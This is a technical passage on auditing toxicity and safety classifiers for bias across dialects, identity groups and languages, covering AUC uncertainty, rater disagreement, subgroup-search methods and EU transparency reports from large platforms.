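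A third filter, LatentGuard, flagged 37 percent of the harmful prompts in standard English and 52 percent of those in African American English. These flags were correct because the prompts were harmful, although Kim and colleagues count the difference as over-flagging. The filter's false positive rate also rose, from 3.8 percent in standard English to 8.1 percent in African American English.

These results depend on how well GPT-5.4 imitates dialects, since no native speakers checked the prompts. Kim and colleagues used a different model to translate the prompts back into standard English and found almost no change in toxicity or meaning. This suggests that the rewriting kept the content, but it doesn't show that the prompts match how people speak these dialects.

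### A mitigation that worked

Kim and colleagues also retrained the kind of model behind NSFW-T on different mixtures of standard English and dialect, keeping the total amount of data fixed. They measured accuracy in 12 groups, one for the harmful and one for the harmless prompts in each variety:

| Training data | Mean accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English only | 95.0% | 68.2% |
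| 0.5% dialect | 97.7% | 84.6% |
| 0.5% dialect, with every group sampled equally often | 98.7% | 90.8% |
| 1% dialect | 99.95% | 99.5% |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 100.0% | 99.95% |

When just 1 percent of the training data was in dialect, the gap almost disappeared. The mean changed by 5 points, while the worst group's score changed by more than 31. The mean changed that much only because five sixths of the test prompts were in dialect. In a test set of mostly standard English, it would barely have changed.

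Real filters will probably need more dialect data than this, because the harmful prompts came from a benchmark of risky requests and the harmless ones from photo captions, so a classifier could tell them apart partly by style. The results for training with little or no dialect data also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points in the worst group.

### Language models as judges

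Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, asked three small language models to rate the toxicity of the same statements in 60 varieties of ten languages, including 9 varieties of Arabic and 11 of English. Software produced nearly all of the dialect versions. The team measured dialect consistency as 1 minus the average difference in accuracy between a language's standard form and its dialects:

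| Judge | Consistency, Arabic | Consistency, English | Consistency, all | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23 | 98.7% | 97.7% | 98.5% | 49.1% |
| Phi-3 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 49.8% |
| NeMo | 95.7% | 96.1% | 91.8% | 48.5% |

For Aya-23 and Phi-3, accuracy in a dialect typically differed from accuracy in the standard form by less than two points, which is close to a null result. Both models did best on North Mesopotamian Arabic among the Arabic varieties, so the standard form wasn't always the easiest.

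The result is less reassuring because the judges disagreed with the human ratings about half the time, and a judge that is often wrong in the standard form has less accuracy to lose in a dialect. Equal accuracy can also hide opposite errors. A judge that rates standard texts too low and dialect texts too high has a consistency of 100 percent if it makes the same number of mistakes on both.

### The same words from different authors

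Suppose 100 people post the same sentence, which contains a slur. Ninety of them belong to the group the slur targets and use it affectionately, and the other ten are outsiders attacking someone. A classifier that receives only the text must give all 100 posts the same score. Every pair of a harmful and a harmless post is then tied, so the AUC for these posts is exactly 0.5, and any threshold flags either all of them or none.

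The same holds for a larger set of sentences if the ratio of insider to outsider posts is the same for each sentence. Harmful and harmless posts then have the same distribution of scores, so no text-only classifier can achieve an AUC above 0.5. It can do better only if some wordings are more typical of attacks than others.

This barely lowers a pooled AUC. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless items, including the 100 posts, and the classifier ranks the other items perfectly but scores the sentence above all of them. The pooled AUC is still 0.99, although the site would remove all 90 affectionate posts.

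Most test sets can't reveal the problem because they give each text one label, regardless of who might have written it. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a test set with two labels per text. They made 109 templates from tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and filled each template with different slurs. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged whether each text would be harmful if written by a member of the targeted group, and whether it would be harmful if written by an outsider. They also noted whether the text itself implied that its author was a member of the group.

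The language models did worst on texts that contained those hints, with an F1 of at most 0.24, even though the hints should make classification easier. Telling the models who the author was and asking them to reason step by step helped only a little. Better models could avoid these mistakes, unlike the ties between identical texts.

The F1 scores probably exaggerate how bad the models are, because few texts by insiders are harmful. If 5 percent of texts are harmful, a model that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 30 percent of the rest has an F1 of only 0.21. Dorn and colleagues also chose tweets that an existing toxicity classifier had scored as highly toxic, so the templates are harder to classify than typical tweets by the same people.

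HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences, includes cases that use the same slur in different sentences, such as "We fought hard for queer rights" and an insult containing "queer". The text alone is enough to tell these apart. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that four models in the original HateCheck study classified only about 18 to 40 percent of the harmless reclaimed-slur cases correctly. The same models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, presumably because ordinary training data contain plenty of it. Hartmann and colleagues likewise found that commercial services too often flag reclaimed slurs and replies that oppose hate speech.

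Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds moderation systems, ran newer guards on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. They calculated how often hateful statements without slurs or swearing outranked harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as mentions of an identity, quotations of hate speech and, in English, reclaimed slurs. For human annotators, who gave only yes/no verdicts, the table uses the same formula as for the prompt filters:

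| | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters | Mean of 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Human annotators | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged 52 percent of the reclaimed-slur cases in English. The larger version had a mean AUC 13 points higher but did no better on Hindi in Latin letters. A language detector that reports only "Hindi" would merge these texts with Hindi in its usual script, where the results could be quite different. Developers built the guards to screen requests to chatbots, so the guards' scores on hate speech may understate how well they do that job.

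As with slurs, the meaning of other messages can depend on the sender. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from a stranger grooming a child or from an older sibling planning a surprise. An operator who knows the sender and the rest of the conversation could tell the two apart, but would have to analyse more of people's private messages.

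### Terms associated with particular countries

Researchers usually start bias tests with a list of identities, so they overlook groups missing from it. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, tried to find relevant terms automatically. They used Perspective to score 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, and picked out words that were unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets. They then inserted each word into 33 template sentences in place of "person" and grouped the words by how they changed the scores.

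Perspective scored some harmless sentences too high and some offensive ones too low. It gave "You are a Tamilian!" 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" 0.17. It gave a sentence with a strong Hindi swear word 0.10, but 0.97 when the English equivalent replaced it. Raters in each country mostly confirmed the word groupings. Raters in India found words like "muslim" and "hindu", which raised the scores, no more offensive than words that had little effect. Nigerian raters were an exception, because they found the corresponding group of words more offensive than the words that had little effect.

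The tweets had no toxicity labels, so Ghosh and colleagues calculated AUCs on a different model and dataset. They trained a classifier on Jigsaw's labelled comments and treated the comments containing each of 120 terms as a group. They then tried to reduce bias by training further on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each term. BPSN AUC, the chance that a toxic comment without the term outranks a harmless one with it, changed as follows:

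| Typical words in the cluster | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | Change in BPSN AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| muslim, indian, feminist | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.01 |
| coward, loser, hypocrite | 0.88 | 0.71 | +0.11 |
| corrupt, arrogant, terrorist | 0.87 | 0.83 | +0.04 |
| journalist, wife, child | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |

The overall AUC was 0.97 both before and after, so it reflected neither the 0.71 nor the improvement of 0.11. But the improvement was mainly on harmless comments that contain insults. There was almost no improvement on comments that mention Muslims or Indians, where the bias is harder to defend. Two simpler remedies, deleting the comments with these terms and masking the terms, lowered the overall AUC to 0.95 and 0.96 and also lowered the average subgroup AUC.

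The study calculates all these AUCs on comments grouped by the terms they mention, regardless of who wrote them. A comment about Indian politics may fall into several of the 120 groups even if an American wrote it, while an Indian's comment about cricket falls into none. The study therefore doesn't measure how well the classifier works for people in India.

### Author, dialect and mentioned identity

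Sap and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons between a dialect and a group of authors. They ran their classifiers on tweets with an inferred dialect, and also on tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their own race in a survey. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset gave these average probabilities of being offensive:

| | African American | White | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
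| By dialect of the tweet | 38.7% | 18.5% | 2.1 |
| By reported race of the author | 20.0% | 13.5% | 1.5 |

The gap between groups of authors is smaller than the gap between dialects, probably because many African Americans write most of their tweets in other kinds of English. An average over authors would therefore understate the problem for someone who writes mainly in African American English, and the dialect figure would overstate it for African Americans in general.

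Other figures compare texts by the identity they mention, which may not be the writer's own. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on web sentences that at least one older filter had flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1 percent of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. The figures were 48.1 and 33.0 percent for MD-Judge, and 68.3 and 43.6 percent for Qwen3Guard.

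These are flag rates, and the sentences about the two groups may differ in content. One of the older filters, a list of sexual words, matched 76.8 percent of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5 percent of those about cisgender people, so some of the guards' flags could be correct under a policy against sexual content. But two student annotators said they would keep 91.3 percent of the guard-flagged sentences in a sample of 500. The sample over-represented cases where the systems disagreed, so this percentage doesn't apply to all flagged sentences.

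*Dialect vs Demographics* describes research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text named their race, but made negative judgments when only the dialect suggested it.

Reducing a classifier's errors for one kind of group may not reduce them for another. Jigsaw's extra training text reduced Perspective's errors on identity terms. But in December 2018, a year after Dixon and colleagues described this method, Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's scores still rose with the amount of African American English (AAE) in a tweet, with a correlation of 0.45 in the larger dataset. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and its AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", 95 percent. Neither sentence mentions an identity, so a test based on identity terms would not include them.

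## How far a figure for one group can be trusted

Suppose an operator reports an AUC of 0.90 for comments in one dialect of Bangla. If the test set has only a few harmful comments in that dialect, the true value could easily be 0.80. Raters who don't speak the dialect may have labelled its comments wrongly. The classifier may also fail only on some of the dialect's comments, such as those about religion, and a single figure for the dialect would hide that failure. In this section a group can be a language, a dialect, the comments that mention an identity or, in the medical examples, a set of patients.

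### Sampling error

The standard error of an AUC is the typical distance between the value from one test set and the value that an unlimited supply of similar items would give. For m harmful items, n harmless items and an AUC of A, Hanley and McNeil give this formula, which they credit to Bamber:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)}

Q₁ is the chance that two random harmful items both outrank one random harmless item, and Q₂ is the chance that one random harmful item outranks two random harmless ones. An analyst can count both from the scores or approximate them from the AUC alone:

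Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

The approximation assumes that scores follow exponential distributions. For AUCs of 0.8 or more, it gives slightly larger standard errors than bell curves do.

If the dialect has 20 harmful and 400 harmless comments and an AUC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853, so

SE = √[(0.09 + 0.16 + 17.01) / 8,000] = 0.046

More data helps only if it includes more harmful comments:

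| Harmful comments | Harmless comments | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 0.046 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.046 |
| 200 | 400 | 0.015 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 0.015 |

With only 20 harmful comments, a single one that scores below everything else lowers the AUC by 0.05, however many harmless comments there are. The 8,000 pairs in the first row overlap so much that they provide only as much information as 42 independent pairs. The US exams in the earlier mammography example also included few positives, only 102 cancers, so their AUC of 0.838 has a standard error of about 0.025.

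The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives 0.81 to 0.99. But Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that estimates near 1 are skewed towards 0.5, so a symmetric interval is too optimistic when the AUC is high and the sample is small. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back gives 0.77 to 0.96. Results from this test set therefore can't show whether the classifier is excellent or mediocre.

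Comparing two groups takes even more data, because both figures are uncertain. By Hanley and McNeil's calculation, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs about 228 harmful and 228 harmless items from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.90 and 0.95.

That calculation assumes separate items, which suits a comparison of two dialects. It doesn't suit a comparison of two classifiers on the same comments, because both tend to misrank the same difficult ones. For this, statisticians usually use a method that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988. Each harmful comment gets the share of harmless comments it outranks, and each harmless comment gets the share of harmful comments that outrank it. For the earlier example of seven comments, the harmful shares are 1, 1 and 0.625, with a variance of 0.047, and the harmless shares are 0.667,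 0.833, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.025. The standard error is then

√(0.047 / 3 + 0.025 / 4) = 0.15

With two classifiers, every comment has two such shares, one for each classifier. The method uses the covariance between them to calculate the standard error of the difference between the two AUCs, which can be smaller than the standard error of either AUC.

### Testing many groups at once

If a classifier serves 20 groups equally well, an audit that runs an independent test on each group at the 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). If every group has a true AUC of 0.90 and is measured on 20 harmful and 400 harmless comments, the lowest of the 20 measured AUCs will typically be about 0.81. Worst-group AUC and the AUC gap both depend on this lowest value, so they look worse as an audit adds small groups.

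The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each is tested at the 0.25 percent level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent but makes real failures harder to detect. A group of this size would need a measured AUC below 0.76 to count as worse than 0.90, so an audit would detect a group with a true AUC of 0.80 only about a quarter of the time, compared with a little over half the time without the correction. Other methods limit the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged groups, which is less strict and usually makes more sense for an audit meant to decide where to look next.

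Shrinkage changes the estimates themselves. It moves each group's AUC towards the average of all groups, and moves noisy figures furthest:

shrunken AUC = w × group's AUC + (1 − w) × average AUC, where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true AUCs across groups. Suppose τ is 0.03, the average is 0.90 and a group has a measured AUC of 0.80. With 20 harmful and 400 harmless comments, the standard error at this AUC is 0.060 and the shrunken value is 0.88. With ten times as many comments of each kind, the shrunken value is 0.83. Shrunken figures are closer to the truth on average, but they make a small group with a real problem look almost normal. An operator who publishes them should therefore publish the raw figures too.

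### When only some items have a group label

Most text datasets don't record which group an item belongs to, so researchers often annotate a sample. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, works out how far a gap measured on such a sample can be from the true gap. Each annotated item contributes its cost, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, divided by its group's share of the data. Items from one group count as positive and items from the other as negative, and the average contribution is the estimated gap. Bernstein's inequality then limits the chance that the estimate is off by more than t:

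P(error > t) ≤ 2 exp[−nt² / (2σ² + 2Ct / (3γ))]

Here n is the number of annotated items, σ² the variance of the contributions, C the largest possible cost and γ a lower bound on the smaller group's share.

Ethayarajh considers a hypothetical system that identifies whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences with stereotypical gender roles than on other sentences. Confirming that gap with 95 percent confidence would take 11,903 sentences, 3.8 times the size of the largest dataset then available for the purpose.

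This is a worst case, because it sets the variance to its maximum of 4, which would mean the system got almost everything wrong. If the system gets 20 percent of sentences wrong, the variance is about 0.8 and the same formula gives roughly 2,450. In Ethayarajh's experiments, the 95 percent intervals contained the true gap every time, which is another sign that they are wider than necessary.

Small groups, however, need very large random samples. If a dialect makes up 5 percent of comments and the error rate is again 20 percent, confirming a gap of 5 points would take a random sample of about 13,400 annotated comments. Deliberately collecting more comments in the dialect is much cheaper. The bounds apply to accuracy, recall and false positive rates, which score each comment separately, but not directly to AUC, which compares pairs of comments.

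### Labels that share the classifier's mistakes

A larger sample doesn't help if the labels are wrong. Suppose a test set has 100 comments in a dialect, 10 of them harmful. Another 30 are harmless but contain a word that outsiders consider rude, and raters from outside the community mark these as toxic too. One classifier has learned to copy the raters, and gives a score of 0.9 to everything they call toxic and 0.1 to the rest. A second classifier gives 0.9 only to the 10 harmful comments.

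| | AUC with the raters' labels | AUC with correct labels | Harmless comments scoring 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters | 1.00 | 0.83 | 30 of 90 |
| Correct | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0 of 90 |

A developer who trusted the raters would choose the first classifier and report a perfect AUC for the dialect. If the same raters labeled more comments, the confidence interval would narrow, but the AUC would still be wrong.

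Careless labelling can lower a group's measured AUC, while raters who share the classifier's prejudices can raise it. If a classifier separates 100 harmful comments from 900 harmless ones perfectly, but raters mark a random 5 percent of the harmless ones as harmful, its measured AUC is only about 0.84.

### What changes when the raters change

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three pools of US raters label the same 25,500 news comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and one was neither. Each comment got five ratings from each pool, on a four-point scale. For about 12 percent of comments, the average rating from the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the third pool's by at least one point. With only five ratings per pool, some of these differences must be due to chance. But 71 percent of the disputed comments mentioned an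 identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed.

The disagreements went in both directions, so neither identity pool was simply more lenient or stricter than the third pool. Four of the five raters in the third pool called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. Overall, though, the LGBTQ pool was slightly more likely than the third pool to call comments toxic. The African American pool didn't differ significantly from the third pool.

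Goyal and colleagues then trained one model on each pool's labels and calculated AUCs on existing test sets:

| Model | AUC on HateCheck | AUC on Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on third pool | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| Trained on LGBTQ pool | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| Trained on African American pool | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.664 | 0.974 |

The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels had the highest AUC on HateCheck and the lowest on Civil Comments. The test sets differ in both content and labels, so this doesn't prove that the LGBTQ raters' judgments caused the reversal. But general crowd workers labeled Civil Comments, so even a model that reproduced LGBTQ raters' judgments perfectly would have a lower AUC there if the two groups of raters disagreed.

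Other studies suggest that recruiting raters by identity only partly solves the problem. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts much less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and were slightly more likely to call posts in African American English racist (0.09). White and Black raters didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the African American English posts. The study included only five such posts, and 13 percent of the raters were Black, so it could have missed a modest difference. Even so, a developer who recruited raters by race alone could have kept much of the bias.

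In a second set of posts, Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

For each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected six ratings, half from members of the group and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of posts, more often because outsiders called a post toxic that members considered harmless than the other way around. For posts about Asian people, however, outsiders tended to miss harm that Asian raters saw.

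Measured against the members' labels, Perspective was 58.6 percent accurate, OpenAI's moderation service 63.6 percent and Llama Guard 3 68.7 percent. About 60 percent of the posts are harmless, so a program that flagged nothing would be about as accurate as Perspective. The original posts are machine-written, and language models wrote the conversations around many of them, so these figures may not apply to real traffic.

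The results for single groups are much less certain. Perspective was right on 50.7 percent of posts about Black people and 69.2 percent of posts about women. These percentages imply test sets of about 71 and 107 posts, so the 95 percent confidence intervals run from 39 to 62 percent for posts about Black people and from 60 to 78 percent for posts about women.

Suvarna and colleagues also fine-tuned one language model on different sets of labels and tested each version against the members' labels. The model matched them on 75.2 percent of posts after training on the members' labels, 74.9 percent after training on a majority vote of members and outsiders, and 72.3 percent after training on the outsiders' labels. The first two results differ by about two of the 669 posts, too few to show that members' labels make better training data than the majority vote.

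### Learning from biased labels

In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) tested whether a small set of human labels can correct for a large set of biased ones. They kept the human labels on 46,232 comments and replaced those on another 878,620 with predictions from partly trained neural networks, which were biased against comments mentioning certain identities. They then compared ways of training on the combined data.

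A model trained only on the human labels had an AUC of about 0.942. Training on all the data and then fine-tuning on the human labels gave the best AUC, about 0.949. But in every model, a harmless comment that mentioned an identity group scored higher than another harmless comment about 68 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no shift. The shift was slightly smaller in the model trained only on human labels, so the extra data raised the AUC without making the scores more comparable across groups.

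Neural networks made the bad labels in this experiment, and human prejudice may be harder to correct. The human labels may also be biased, which an AUC calculated from them can't reveal.

### Is there one correct label?

Whether these disagreements count as errors depends on what the label is for. If a site has a written rule against certain slurs, a label is correct when it follows the rule, and a rater who ignores the rule is wrong whatever their background. If the label is meant to record whether readers feel attacked, two raters can disagree and both be right. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, accepts a single label in the first case but calls it counterproductive in the second. More than half of the datasets it surveyed (78) report nothing about who the raters were, so people using them often can't tell whose judgment a label reflects.

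People who favour several labels can cite *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which links sharply divided toxicity ratings to raters' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it tests. Letting the targeted group decide may not settle the label, because its members also disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing slurs that their own communities have reclaimed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.15 for a slur against gay people, 0.06 for one against Black people and 0.21 for one against women. The raters came from networks of AI researchers and were too few to represent their communities, but their answers are enough to show that people in the same community can judge these posts differently.

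A compromise is to keep one scale and correct for strict and lenient raters. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes how the Berkeley hate speech corpus does this with a statistical model that estimates each comment's severity and each rater's leniency together. This works if some raters are only stricter than others, but not in the dialect example, where outsiders rank the comments in a different order from the speakers.

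An operator must still either remove a post or leave it up, so someone's judgment has to prevail. But a test report can give a separate AUC for each pool of raters, using that pool's labels, as Goyal and colleagues suggest when they propose measuring which models are best according to whom. If the same classifier comes first with every set of labels, the developer can choose it without deciding which raters are right.

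### Searching for groups that nobody listed

A classifier could do well on Bangla comments and on comments about religion but fail on Bangla comments about religion. Checking every combination by hand is impractical, because 18 languages, nine identities and ten topics make 1,620 combinations, and most would contain only a few harmful comments.

Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, automate the search. An analyst first records attributes for every item, such as language, topic and length. The program then works as follows:

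1. It splits the data into one part for searching and another for testing.
2. In the search part, it forms groups from combinations of attributes, such as "Bangla and religion", and subtracts each group's AUC from the overall AUC.
3. It multiplies this gap by the group's size and by its class balance, which is the number of items in the smaller class divided by the number in the larger. The analyst can strengthen or weaken both weights.
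4. It skips a combination's narrower versions if even the worst possible one couldn't reach the list of top results. On one dataset this cut the search from about 20 hours to 12 minutes.
5. It subtracts the best score of any broader group, so "Bangla and religion" ranks highly only if it is clearly worse than "Bangla" and "religion" separately.
6. In the test part, it draws 1,000 random sets of items with the same numbers of positives and negatives as the group. The p-value is the share of these sets with a gap at least as large.
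7. It corrects the p-values for the number of groups tested, with a method that remains valid when groups overlap.

The weights and tests greatly affect which groups the search finds. On census data about income, a plain search for the largest gaps returned five groups with an average of 27 people and AUCs close to zero, and none passed the significance test. The full procedure found groups averaging 6,492 people, with AUCs about 0.06 below the overall figure, and 77 of its top 100 passed. Siegl and colleagues also planted a failure by reversing the scores of 54 people, which lowered their AUC from 0.90 to 0.1. The full procedure ranked this group first, while the plain search missed it.

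A moderation team would have to choose the weights carefully. At the full size weight, a group of 6,000 comments with a gap of 0.06 gets a score of 360 before the balance weight, while a dialect with 200 comments and a gap of 0.30 gets only 60. The search also compares AUCs calculated within each group, so it can't find a group whose classifier scores are all too high, and it can only find groups that the recorded attributes describe.

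Decision trees are another way to search. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, repeatedly split the data where the difference in performance between the two sides is largest relative to its standard error. They then remove splits that don't hold up in cross-validation. Because this method selects groups that look unusual, they recommend measuring performance in the final groups on separate data.

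Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, calculate a separate AUC for each person instead of starting with fixed groups. Each AUC uses all the pairs in the data but gives more weight to pairs of people similar to that person. Someone at a distance of d, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a weight of (1 − d)¹⁵, which is 0.46 at a distance of 0.05 and 0.04 at 0.2. A pair's weight is the product of its two members' weights. The researchers then train a second model to predict this localized AUC from people's characteristics, and use it to divide new people into a half with higher predicted AUCs and a half with lower ones.

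Ren and colleagues say this avoids the loss of statistical power that comes from splitting data into subsets. That seems too strong, because distant people have almost no weight, so each localized AUC still depends mainly on a small neighbourhood. But the difference between the halves did appear in new data. The team used a US survey to find where a widely used heart-risk model was weak, then tested the division on 355,122 people in the UK. The model's AUC was 0.76 in the stronger half and 0.71 in the weaker one, and the 95 percent intervals didn't overlap.

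They also ran their method on artificial data in which the recorded characteristics were pure noise, and the curves for the two halves overlapped, as they should. Anyone searching for weak groups can run a similar check by shuffling the attributes among the items. If the search finds weak groups just as often after shuffling, it is finding noise. If the true AUC were 0.90 in all of 1,000 groups, each with 20 harmful and 400 harmless comments, the worst group would typically appear to have an AUC of about 0.75 by chance.

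A group's AUC can really be low without the classifier being at fault. In another of Ren and colleagues' simulations, the model was correct by construction and had an overall AUC of 0.81, yet the method found halves with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.88. The weaker half consisted of people with middling scores, who are hard for any model to classify from the same information. Similarly, a group of comments with a low AUC might contain mostly borderline insults. Ren and colleagues suggest comparing the group's AUC with the AUC expected if the model's predicted probabilities were right. Only an AUC below that value suggests that the model is wrong for the group.

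### What to publish with a group's figure

A figure for one group needs to be accompanied by at least the numbers of harmful and harmless items, an uncertainty interval, the source of the labels, and how the tester decided which items belong to the group. For the Bangla dialect, an operator might write, "AUC 0.90 (95 percent interval 0.77 to 0.96), from 20 harmful and 400 harmless comments. Three speakers of the dialect labelled each comment, and the commenters reported their own dialect." If the tester found the group through a search, readers also need to know how many groups the search covered and whether the figure comes from data not used in the search.

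Testers omit how they assigned group membership more often than any other detail, and the method can change the result considerably. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues used software to pick out posts in African American English, and its output correlated at only 0.60 with that of detectors that also take race into account. Mistakes in assigning membership usually make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless comments in a dialect and 5 percent of other harmless comments. If three in ten of the harmless comments that the software assigns to the dialect don't belong there, the measured rate for the dialect will be about 22 percent.

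## What deployed systems disclose and which conditions they meet

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest of any law to requiring platforms to report results by group. Article 42(2)(c) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, "broken down by each official language of the Member States". The groups in this section are therefore mostly languages. The article doesn't require figures by dialect, author or mentioned identity, and the EU's 24 official languages don't include Arabic or Russian, which many EU residents write in.

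Platforms used to choose their own indicators. X used the number of appeals and successful appeals in each country to indicate its possible rate of error. A common template has applied since 1 July 2025, and platforms published their first reports using it in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The template includes accuracy (the share of all items that the system classifies correctly), precision and recall, both overall and for each language.

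### The first reports in the common format

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of eight large social networks for July to December 2025. The overall figures and the breakdowns were:

| Platform | Breakdown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
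| Instagram | 24 languages | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| X | 7 languages | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 |
| Snapchat | By country | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | By country | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| YouTube, users' content | By country | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube, ads | By country | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 |
| Pinterest | None | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

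Only Facebook and Instagram followed the template. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn. In one place it says LinkedIn gave figures for 22 languages, and in another it criticises LinkedIn for reporting by country. The first account is more likely to be right, because the paper also says that three platforms reported by country, and those three are TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, so it used countries as a proxy. Countries are a poor proxy because people in one country post in several languages. Belgium has three official languages, and a figure for Austria or Germany covers posts in Turkish and English as well as German. A shift like the one in Perspective's German scores would change a country's average only slightly if many of the posts were in other languages.

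LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, X and YouTube published another round of reports in August 2026, according to the European Commission's list.

### Why an accuracy of 1.00 means so little

Facebook's classifiers missed almost half of the harmful content, yet their accuracy rounds to 1.00. With precision P, recall R and prevalence π,

accuracy = 1 − π × [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P]

The terms in the square brackets add up to the number of mistakes per harmful item, which is the share of harmful items that the classifier misses plus the number of harmless items it wrongly flags for each harmful one. Facebook's figures give 0.50 mistakes per harmful item, so if 0.1 percent of posts are harmful, accuracy is 99.95 percent. A classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.9 percent accurate.

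Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20 to 0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and that of adult nudity at 0.07 to 0.08 percent. At such levels, accuracy barely differs between a language on which a classifier works well and one on which it works badly. With a prevalence of 0.1 percent and a precision of 96 percent, a language with a recall of 90 percent has an accuracy of 99.99 percent and one with a recall of 10 percent has an accuracy of 99.91 percent, both of which round to 1.00 when written as fractions to two decimal places.

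For users' content, YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015, which means that its automated systems caught 15 in every 10,000 harmful items. The same formula, solved for π, gives a prevalence of about 1.1 percent. At that prevalence, a system that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 0.9892, exactly the figure YouTube reported. YouTube's moderation seems unlikely to be this ineffective, so the company may have counted something unusual as a miss. Trujillo and colleagues note that YouTube gave ranges where the template asks for averages.

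Solving for π works for the other platforms too, if each one calculated its three figures on the same items:

| Platform | Implied share of harmful items |
|---|---|
| Facebook | About 1% at most |
| YouTube, users' content | 1.1% |
| Instagram | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | Roughly 3 to 11% |
| YouTube, ads | 59% |
| Pinterest | Roughly 63 to 86% |
| X | 75% |
| TikTok | About 96% |
| Snapchat | No possible value |

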